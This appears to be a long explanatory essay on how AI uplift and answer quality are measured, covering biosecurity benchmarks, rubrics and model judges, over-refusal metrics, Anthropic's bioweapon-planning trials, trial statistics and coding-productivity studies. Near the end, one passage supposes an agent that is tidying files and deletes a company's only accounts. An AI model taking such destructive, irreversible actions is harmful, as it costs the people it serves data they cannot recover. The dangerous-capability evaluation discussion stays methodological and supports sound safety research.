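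Ho and Berg still consider the VCT much more informative than two other common tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and ProtocolQA. They describe the questions in the Proxy as closer to a science quiz than to real work. ProtocolQA asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published protocols, and Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people really make. They add that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol, which is an objection about *w* rather than the quality of the model's answers.

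Their main conclusion is that low scores on such tests are more informative than high ones. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge is unlikely to help anyone much, so a low score is reassuring, at least if it reflects the model's full ability. A high score is ambiguous because knowledge is only part of what a person needs. By June 2025, models scored close to the maximum on most of the public tests, though not on the VCT, so most scores were ambiguous. The Beam report also cautions that the VCT measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

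Answer keys have a more basic limit as measures of quality, because a model that picks an option hasn't written a protocol that anyone could grade for completeness or usability. Picking the right option shows that the model can recognise or work out a fact.

### Rubrics

To grade free text, evaluators usually write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) sets out rules for experts who write rubrics. Each criterion should test one thing, and a judge should be able to apply it without facts that only the expert knows. The rubric should also be complete enough that any response meeting every positive criterion and triggering no negative one is actually a good answer.

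*Rubricon* (2026) is a system that generates rubrics automatically. Before adding a criterion, the model has to look for a plausible wrong answer that would pass it and a plausible right answer that would fail. In the cell-culture case, "gives an incubator temperature" would pass the answer that recommends 52 °C. "Gives 37 °C" would fail that answer, but it would also fail a correct answer about insect cells, which grow at lower temperatures. The criterion therefore has to specify the kind of cell.

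Readers can't run this check on a rubric they haven't seen. Ho and Berg discuss a trial in which Anthropic scored people's plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline, which would be 125 per cent. That could make sense if scores can go above 100, but Anthropic published neither the range nor the rubric. There are good reasons to keep such a rubric private, but it's harder to see the danger in publishing the maximum score.

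### Model judges

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often give the rubric to a language model instead. This can work well when the rubric supplies much of the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges marked a set of answer sheets. They gave an empty sheet zero in all 432 gradings, and gave the reference sheet at least 90 per cent of the marks in 285 of 288. These are the easiest cases, so passing them is a minimum requirement for a judge. *EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics. In one of its rubrics, for a maths problem, a single criterion contained the expected answer and carried 80 per cent of the weight, so a judge using it is mostly applying an answer key.

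Criteria such as "coherence" give the judge much less guidance. The rubric in *Model vs. User* (2026) scores coherence together with grammar and natural phrasing, and puts a short, well-formed response in the top band, from 85 to 100. "Keep the incubator at 52 °C" would qualify even if the temperature were wrong. Measuring how a text reads is legitimate, but the score should not be treated as a measure of overall quality. Some evaluators make this limit clear. For example, the fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells the judge not to penalise false claims.

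Coherence scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports a rescoring of 960 responses after a coherence rubric with contradictory instructions about factual accuracy was corrected. The judge gave 872 of them (90.8 per cent) the full 100 points, although the set included refusals and answers cut off at the length limit. The rescoring also used a different judge, so the effect of the new wording alone is unknown.

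In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix vague criteria by making them countable. They mainly studied emotional support, which has no answer key. Their rule for consistency, for example, starts at 10 points and subtracts two for each clear self-contradiction and one for each abrupt change of tone. Rewriting criteria this way cut the spread of scores among strong judges by 85 per cent, but made little difference to a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B.

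Judges can misread a scoring rule even when it is based on something countable. On the consistency criterion, called "contradiction severity", one judge scored 222 conversations at 8 or more, and another scored 218 of those same conversations below 3. Huang and colleagues think the judges most likely disagreed because the wording didn't make clear whether 10 meant no contradictions or many. They dropped the criterion from their main results.

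Getting judges to agree doesn't make them accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made a panel of model judges agree more with one another but no more with human graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether judges follow the rubric. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with detailed grading criteria, and reversed the meaning of each criterion while leaving the conversation and response unchanged. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict. Gemma did so in only 16.8 per cent of cases and LLaMA in 32.2 per cent. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so bad reversals may explain some of these failures, but probably not most.

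A judge that ignores the criterion may be scoring its general impression of the response. Across the 49 models that Huang and colleagues tested, a single factor accounted for 89.7 per cent of the variance in scores on nine criteria that were meant to be separate. Models that are good at one part of emotional support may be good at all of it, but a halo effect, in which one strong point raises the marks for everything else, would produce the same pattern.

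Raw correlations can make a measure of fluency look like a measure of content. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes a score for language learners' speech that uses only features related to fluency. The score correlated between .68 and .77 with all ten criteria in the assessment, including how logical the speech was. Among speakers with the same overall mark, though, it correlated +.44 with fluency and −.17 with logic. Some negative correlation is expected, since a speaker who reaches the same mark with better fluency will tend to be weaker elsewhere.

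Huang and colleagues also compared their rubric with human ratings, using 65 conversations in which one person supported another. Rubric scores correlated .40 with the supporters' ratings of how relevant their own replies were, .17 with how empathetic the other person found them, and .06 with the fall in that person's emotional intensity. With so few conversations, a modest positive relationship with that fall is still possible, but the rubric scores are poor evidence that people felt better.

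### Useful compliance

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, combined the two kinds of measurement covered so far. They were trying to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, but pointed out that a model can answer a request and still be wrong or unhelpful. So they had people rate the answers that three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to 200 such requests. Three raters judged each of the 600 answers without knowing which version had written it.

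The raters recorded whether each answer was an unwarranted refusal and scored its helpfulness, correctness and completeness from 1 to 5. An answer counts as "useful compliance" if it is not an unwarranted refusal and scores at least 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. In symbols,

UC = 1 if *r* = 0, *h* ≥ 4 and *c* ≥ 4, and otherwise UC = 0,

where *r* marks an unwarranted refusal, *h* is the helpfulness score and *c* the correctness score. The useful compliance rate is the average of UC over the 200 requests. In the table, the middle column of results comes from subtracting the other two from 100.

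| Version of the model | Refused | Answered, but not usefully | Useful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.5% | 12.0% | 66.5% |
| ACTOR, an earlier method | 15.0% | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| GOAL, Chen and colleagues' method | 10.0% | 14.0% | 76.0% |

Counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated the rate of useful answers by 12 to 15 percentage points. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ACTOR answered 13 more of the 200 requests but gave only 7 more useful answers. GOAL answered 23 more and gave 19 more useful ones.

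Chen and colleagues conclude that response quality improved as refusals fell, but the table supports the slightly weaker claim that GOAL produced more answers of about the same quality. Of the responses that weren't refusals, 85 per cent were useful after ordinary fine-tuning (66.5 out of 78.5) and 84 per cent with GOAL (76 out of 90). That is still a worthwhile result, because the model could have replaced its refusals with empty replies.

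GPT-5.1 judged the same answers. It scored useful compliance 2 to 2.5 points higher than the human raters did but ranked the three versions in the same order, so its judgments were a reasonable substitute for the human ratings in this comparison.

The formula for usefulness leaves out completeness, although the raters scored it and it received the lowest average of the three quality scores for every version. A laboratory protocol with a missing step could therefore count as useful. So could one with a small error, since the formula accepts a correctness score of 4 out of 5. This is probably fine for everyday questions, but a single wrong temperature in a protocol can kill a cell culture.

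In the uplift formula, useful compliance roughly estimates *a* × *q*, the share of requests that get a good answer. It gives no information about *s*, *m* or *w*, because nobody tried to use the answers.

### The transcripts of April 2026

In April 2026, experts showed the *New York Times* alarming chatbot transcripts. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that plausible text differs from what someone would need to act. The experts and the companies were largely making claims about different constructs.

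The transcripts are good evidence about behaviour. If they are authentic, the models gave these responses at least once, which refutes any claim that they never do. The transcripts don't show how often this happens, because a newspaper could print the same alarming response whether it occurred once in three attempts or once in 3,000. To judge the frequency, a reader would need to know how many conversations the experts tried, how they worded their requests, and how they chose which transcripts to show.

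The experts' alarm is weaker evidence about quality, though not worthless, since they were better placed than most readers to notice whether the content was correct. An expert might be alarmed because a response is accurate, because the model was willing to discuss the subject at all, or because it volunteered something unprompted. Experts can also fill in missing steps without noticing, which makes an incomplete text look complete. A better test would mix the transcripts with texts that contain known errors and have specialists grade them all against a fixed rubric, without telling them which texts came from a chatbot. A second, independent group of graders would be especially valuable because a newspaper cannot print the material for its readers to check.

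The transcripts cannot establish uplift because they don't show anyone attempting a task, with or without the chatbot. An expert's reaction to the text is a poor guide to what a novice could do with it, and a search engine might have supplied the same information.

The companies were therefore right that alarming text doesn't prove that anyone could act on it. But to show that the transcripts were harmless, they would need evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on what "plausible" means. If it means that the text looks right but contains errors or gaps, the companies are making a claim about quality. They could support it by having independent specialists grade the full transcripts and report how serious the flaws are. Finding some flaw would not be enough, because a user with training might be able to correct it.

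If the companies mean that even a correct text would not be enough, they are making a claim about uplift. The text might not be enough because the work also requires manual skill or a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg take both obstacles seriously, but think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. To show that the text makes no practical difference, the companies would need to compare people who have it with similar people who have only their usual tools. The comparison would have to include both novices and people with some training, since the two groups lack different things.

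Anthropic was more cautious when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It switched on stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons. It also said it was unsure how uplift measured in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift. Given that uncertainty, the difference between plausible text and action is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't by itself show that the text is safe.

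### When the decisive test is unsafe

A biologist can check a cell-culture protocol by following it and seeing whether the cells grow. Nobody can ethically test a protocol for a dangerous pathogen this way, so evaluators have to judge its correctness from indirect evidence.

The obvious substitute is an expert's opinion, but specialists averaged 22.1 per cent on the VCT's hard practical questions in their own areas, so any one expert may well be wrong about a difficult step. If several experts grade separately, an evaluator can at least see where they disagree and report that instead of averaging the grades. Even unanimous experts may share a mistaken belief that only an experiment would expose.

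Evaluators can test how well experts judge quality by giving them harmless protocols with known results, some with errors added. The test estimates how many errors the experts miss and how many sound steps they reject, and it also works for model judges. The added errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, a weakness Ho and Berg found in ProtocolQA. Errors from failed but harmless experiments would be better where laboratories have kept records of them.

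A proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one, allows a model's protocols to be tested physically. If a model writes good protocols for harmless work that needs similar techniques, its dangerous protocols are more likely to be good too. How much more likely depends on whether the two tasks go wrong in the same ways, which is again a matter of expert judgment. Ho and Berg warn that a proxy can be too simple, or can come with equipment that a malicious user would have to find. Success on the proxy might then be weak evidence about the steps that make the dangerous task hard.

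When no decisive test is available, experts can usually be more confident that a protocol would fail than that it would work. One fatal error is enough to rule a protocol out, but approving it requires judging every step and how the steps work together. A finding that a model's text contains a fatal error therefore deserves more trust than a finding that it contains none.

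## How real-world uplift is estimated

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they would have achieved with their ordinary tools. Nobody can observe both results for one person. For example, a novice who has grown a cell culture with a chatbot's help can't then make a first attempt without it.

Let *Y*₁ be a person's result with access to the model and *Y*₀ the result the same person would get without it. The estimand is the average of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ over a stated population, or the ratio of the two averages. Researchers can observe only one of the two results for each person, so they have to estimate the other from similar people.

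### Random assignment and ordinary tools

If novices decide for themselves whether to use the chatbot, the keenest might choose it. Keen novices probably grow more cells with or without help, so comparing users with non-users would overstate the chatbot's effect. Randomly assigning access prevents this because keenness, skill and free time then differ between the groups only by chance, and those differences matter less in larger groups.

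Some novices with access may never open the chatbot. Their results still count towards their group, because excluding them would reintroduce self-selection. The trial therefore estimates the effect of access, which is usually smaller than the effect of use.

Randomisation can't prevent problems that arise during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several: control participants use a chatbot against the rules, people in the same team share what they learn, or the developer updates the model halfway through. Suppose the true effect is 30 percentage points, but a fifth of the control group uses the same chatbot and benefits as much as the treatment group. The measured effect is then 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. The guidelines recommend monitoring compliance, fixing the model version, and choosing a unit of randomisation that accounts for sharing,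 such as whole teams.

The team also has to decide which tools count as ordinary. Web search now often returns summaries written by a language model, so a control group with "only the internet" may have some AI help. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model), the company says it measures help with weapons against the tools available in 2023. That baseline captures everything AI has added since then. A baseline of today's tools captures only what one more model adds, which can be far less. In one of the trials for that card, which involved 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology, access to the model roughly doubled scores compared with the internet alone, but scores with Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from those with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. (In so small a trial, a modest difference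 could easily go unnoticed.)

### Three conditions and three formulas

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a trial needs at least three conditions: people alone with their usual tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. For example, each participant could read a case file and work out why a cell culture died, and a biologist could mark each diagnosis right or wrong.

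| Condition | Attempts | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone, with web search (H) | 100 people | 20 | 20% |
| AI alone (AI) | 100 runs | 60 | 60% |
| Human with AI and web search (HAI) | 100 people | 50 | 50% |

The results give three summary figures:

- Uplift ratio: U = HAI / H = 50 / 20 = 2.5.
- Uplift difference: HAI − H = 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points.
- Synergy ratio: S = HAI / max(H, AI) = 50 / 60 = 0.83.

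The denominator of S is the performance of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better, so a value above 1 means that people and the AI do better together than either does alone. Here the AI helps people a lot, but they would do even better if they just copied its diagnosis. Perhaps some of them overrule it when it is right, or describe the case to it badly. Without an AI-alone condition, researchers could measure the uplift but would not see that people using the AI did worse than the AI alone.

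The AI-alone condition suits only tasks that a model can finish by itself. A chatbot can diagnose from a file why a culture died, for example, but it can't do the physical work of growing one.

Developers sometimes run the AI alone and treat the result as if it came from an assisted person. Anthropic did this when it gave Claude Opus 4 a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, with the model standing in for an "uplifted novice". The model beat experts on 17 questions, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. The substitution assumes that novices pass on the model's answers intact. In the invented data, it would estimate assisted people's score at 60 per cent, when it is 50.

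### Ratio or difference

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure. A reader can grasp "five times as good" without knowing anything about the task. They also argue that ratios are comparable across tasks scored in percentages, items per minute or points for quality, because the units cancel. Ratios are also useful when the outcome is rare and terrible. A rise in success from 1 to 5 per cent sounds negligible when described as four percentage points, but it means that five times as many people succeed.

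The same ratio can describe very different changes. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 10 to 50 per cent both give U = 5, but among 1,000 people who try, the first means 40 extra successes and the second means 400. To estimate how much additional harm (or good) a model does, an evaluator has to multiply the difference in success rates by the number of people who try.

The ratio is undefined when H is zero. If nobody could do a task without the model and somebody can with it, Vaccaro and colleagues set U to infinity and call this a "novel-capability flag" that deserves the closest scrutiny. This makes sense if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a trial can observe no successes in its sample even when the true rate is higher. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed with or without the model, and each group has ten people. The chance that nobody in the control group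 succeeds is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and the chance that at least one person in the other group succeeds is about 65 per cent. A useless model would therefore raise the flag in about 23 per cent of such trials.

Ratios of rubric points have a different weakness because they depend on where the scale puts zero. Suppose a control group scores 25 points out of 100 and an assisted group scores 63, a ratio of about 2.5. If 15 points in each group's score were for things that every participant got right, such as writing in full sentences, an evaluator could reasonably remove them. The scores would become 10 and 48, and the ratio would rise to 4.8, although nobody's work had changed. The difference would still be 38 points. Vaccaro and colleagues are right about units, since changing them, say from minutes to hours, doesn't change a ratio. But comparing ratios across tasks also requires a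 scale with a real zero, which a count of successes has and a quality score may not.

Vaccaro and colleagues also ask developers to publish the scores for all three conditions with confidence intervals, so readers can work out whichever measure they need.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Few developers publish trials of uplift on dangerous tasks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had published earlier trials, which Vaccaro and colleagues include in their review, so the comparison presumably covered only recent models.

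To evaluate Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
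|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or a difference of 80 points would create significant additional risk, and that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable. The two thresholds for significant risk coincide only when the control group scores 20 per cent and the assisted group scores 100. The control group scored 25 per cent, so the assisted group could not have reached either threshold unless the rubric allows scores above 100. The 2.8 limit mattered more in practice. Opus 4's ratio was below it, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter protections.

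That caution was sensible, because groups of 8 to 10 people leave a lot of uncertainty. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from about 1.75 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.5. A ratio of 0.8 would mean that the model made plans slightly worse. Both intervals include 2.8.

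A new rubric can also change the ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, taken from its system card. Anthropic later gave 1.53 for the same model, using an updated rubric from Deloitte.

These trials measure text-based uplift, since participants wrote plans but did not carry them out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls such trials imperfect proxies because real attempts also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. It still presents them as evidence that AI could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does, which seems a fair reading of the scores.

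Anthropic calls it conservative to judge written plans by much the same thresholds as it would use for real-world uplift. This is conservative if models help people more with written plans than with practical work, which may well be true, since these models are best at writing. But a novice in a laboratory can tell a model what has just gone wrong and ask what to do next, and a test that ends with a written plan doesn't measure that help.

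Even for written plans, the estimated uplift depends on the endpoint. Opus 4 raised the rubric score by 38 points, but every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If success had meant a plan with no critical failures, all three groups would have scored zero, making the difference between them zero and the ratio undefined.

Comparing one trial with another is riskier still. In a separate series of trials, experts with doctorates wrote a detailed protocol for a difficult virology task. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the average scores were 0.50 with Opus 4, 0.61 with Opus 4.5 and 0.52 with Opus 4.6. Participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. The scores therefore rise with the time allowed, and the lower score with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 does not show that the newest model was a step backwards. Anthropic acknowledges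 that the different conditions may explain some of the differences. Comparing each trial's participants with their own control group is fairer, because both groups had the same time. On that basis, Vaccaro and colleagues give ratios of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, a smaller gap than the raw scores suggest.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95 per cent power, because missing a model that makes a catastrophe possible is worse than raising a false alarm. They combine this with the conventional significance level of 0.05, which is the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. For two equal groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is roughly

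*n* = 13 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 13 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

| Rate without the model | Rate with the model | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 467 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 28 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | 325 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. This ratio alone is not enough to plan a trial, because a fivefold rise can require 28 or 467 people per group, as the table shows. A smaller effect may also matter, but a trial with 28 people per group would have only about an 18 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent.

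*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which requires about 50% more participants for the same power. The stricter level protects against false positives, the usual worry in a field where many findings fail to replicate. For a trial used to decide whether a dangerous model needs safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, because a team that adopts the stricter level without recruiting more people will miss more real effects.

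Small trials can also miss effects that matter, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues' review includes a trial of attack planning by 15 teams, with a ratio of 0.94, and an OpenAI trial with 25 people per condition, with a ratio of 1.15. Neither effect was statistically significant.

A team needs an equivalence test to claim that an effect is small enough to ignore. The team decides beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which is equivalent to checking whether a 90 per cent confidence interval fits inside the chosen limits.

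Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without a model and 12 of 100 succeed with it, and the team has decided that an effect of five points in either direction would matter. The two-point difference is far from statistically significant, but the 90 per cent interval runs from about −5 to +9 points, so the team can't rule out an effect that large. With 1,000 people per group and the same success rates, the interval runs from about −0.3 to +4.3 points, and the team can rule it out. If the only concern is harm, the team needs to check only the upper limit, because a model that makes attackers less successful is not a danger.

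### From a safe task to a dangerous one

A large trial measures uplift precisely on the task it uses, but for dangerous subjects that task has to be a proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reducing the guesswork in choosing a proxy by rating tasks on characteristics such as complexity, the expertise required and the materials involved, and computing how similar any two tasks are. Researchers would then check how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on another, and trust a proxy only if it is similar enough to the real task for such predictions to be accurate.

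Their proposed standards for a good prediction are inconsistent. In the main text, a proxy should explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in performance on similar tasks. In the appendix, the suggested minimum is a correlation of .25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which means the proxy would explain only about 6 per cent of the variation (.25²). A proxy that met the weaker standard could give wrong predictions for most targets.

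They also give an example in which a proxy and its target have a similarity of 0.78, and a formula gives an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid. They stress that the formula's values are only illustrative. With those values, a proxy with no similarity to its target would still have a 68 per cent chance of being valid, so most of the 88 per cent comes from the assumed starting point.

Checking a proxy is a harder problem because it requires uplift figures for the target task too, and nobody can safely collect those for a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose starting by testing whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another. This could expose a bad proxy, but if the proxy passes, evaluators still have to judge whether the pattern extends to the dangerous task, and data on safe tasks can't fully settle that.

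Human trials take months and new AI models appear constantly, so Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. But there is very little data to fit a model that makes these predictions. Their review contains nine uplift ratios from five studies, on several different tasks.

### How the endpoint changes the answer

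Software is a convenient subject for uplift research because much of the work leaves a public record, from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

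| Endpoint | Multiple of the expected level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where new apps became more common but total use in the first three months after launch did not rise. MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary for general readers describes this as no corresponding boost in downloads or user reviews.

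They attribute the shrinking effect to bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and faster coding doesn't speed up either task. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which is low enough that neither can easily replace the other. In a simplified version of the model with one stage and equal weight on both inputs, multiplying the AI's output by 2.8 raises the final output by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 per cent.

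Instead of running a randomised trial, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and that adopting tools without AI did not produce the same effect. These are good checks, but a developer might still adopt a tool just as a big project is starting, and some other change between the two years could contribute to the measured effect. The evidence on apps is weaker because it covers whole marketplaces and doesn't compare developers with and without AI. The study also can't show whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

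The number of commits may be a reasonable measure of a developer's coding speed, but it is a bad measure of whether the public has more useful software. Similarly, a trial in which novices write plans may measure how well they plan, but it is a bad measure of what they could achieve in practice. If the task is dangerous, researchers cannot measure the later stages as they could with software.

### What people believe about their own uplift

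Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19 per cent longer, yet *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that the developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

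That result is now out of date because the tools have improved a great deal. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include zero.

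METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Randomisation can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks people submit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

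METR's trial also had smaller problems. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Others produced work of different quality in the two conditions, for example by writing more tests or documentation in one of them, so time alone didn't capture the difference. Developers who set an agent to work on one task often turned to another while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long either task took. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but the trial is weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

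Self-reports from the same period are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Someone might use it to build a data display in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but would never have been worth a week's work. *The 3x is a feeling*, an account of the survey on the investment site Angels Den, gives a median of 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. It also gives a response rate of about 2 per cent, so respondents may well have been unusually interested in AI. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

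METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) was a smaller exercise, in which transcripts from seven staff members suggested that AI cut the time for assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on real uplift, partly because people use AI most where it helps most. At Anthropic, 16 staff estimated their own gain from Opus 4.6 at 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. The median was lower than in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on the heaviest users.

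Subtracting the 39-point error of early 2025 would not reliably correct such figures, because that error came from 16 people using older tools. The trial does show that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. A developer who reports that AI has doubled his output is also estimating *Y*₀, the work he would have done without AI, and he may not have worked without it for a year.

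### Agents that do the whole task

Uplift is usually about a person who does something with a model's help, but an agent can do almost all of the work itself. For example, a biologist who asks an agent to analyse a thousand microscope images might go to lunch and come back to a finished report.

The definition still works here. Biologists with the agent end up with more finished reports than biologists without it, and the difference is uplift, however little the biologists contributed. The result for people with the agent (HAI) then equals the result for the agent alone (AI), so an AI-alone test supplies half of the comparison. Tests of agents often leave out the other half, the result for people without the agent (H). For example, Anthropic scored Opus 4.6 as an agent on long virology tasks against fixed thresholds of 50 and 80 per cent. That measures output quality, because it includes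 no result for people working without the agent.

Anthropic also took the best of five attempts at these tasks, and HAI matches that score only if the user can recognise the best attempt. On a set of creative biology questions, the earlier Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but would have scored 0.81 if only the best of 30 attempts at each question had counted. Anthropic preferred the average there because an attacker could not check which answers were right.

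Agents also make the success rate per task less informative. If one person can run twenty agents at once, that rate might stay the same while the number of finished tasks rises twentyfold. Demirer and colleagues therefore count an agent's commits as part of its user's output, which raises the estimated effect from 140 to 180 per cent. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) treats agents as separate contributors and measures what happens to the whole project. Both choices are reasonable, but the first measures uplift per person and the second uplift per project, and a project can speed up while some of the people on it do less.

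The definition doesn't apply to results that nobody wanted. An agent that is tidying a company's files might delete the only copy of its accounts. No user was trying to delete them, so H and HAI have no meaning here. An evaluator can still ask a causal question, such as how often companies that run the agent lose data compared with similar companies that don't. The unit of analysis is then the company, and the outcome measured is the rate of accidents. A developer who relied only on human uplift trials would miss this kind of harm.

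## Whether good answers make people more capable

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result is about output quality. Concluding that people can do more with o3 than without it requires five premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

| Premise | Claim | How it could fail for a novice growing cells |
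|---|---|---|
| Quality | The model answers well on its own | The protocol contains an error |
| Resemblance | The test poses the same difficulties as the real task | The test asks about theory, but novices fail because they contaminate the dish |
| Elicitation | Users can draw the good answers out | The novice doesn't say which cells he has and gets a protocol for others |
| Application | Users recognise good answers and act on them | The novice ignores the right advice or can't carry it out |
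| Advantage | The result beats what users achieve with their ordinary tools | A free video teaches the technique better |

Benchmarks provide evidence of quality. A trial that compares people with and without a model tests advantage directly, and if it finds a clear improvement in the outcome that matters, the other premises don't need separate evidence. Those premises become important when a trial finds no improvement, because they suggest why, or when it measures only a proxy for the outcome that matters.

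### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reported a trial of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

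The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are all old models now. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, and much of the difference came from their conversations with the models.

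| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

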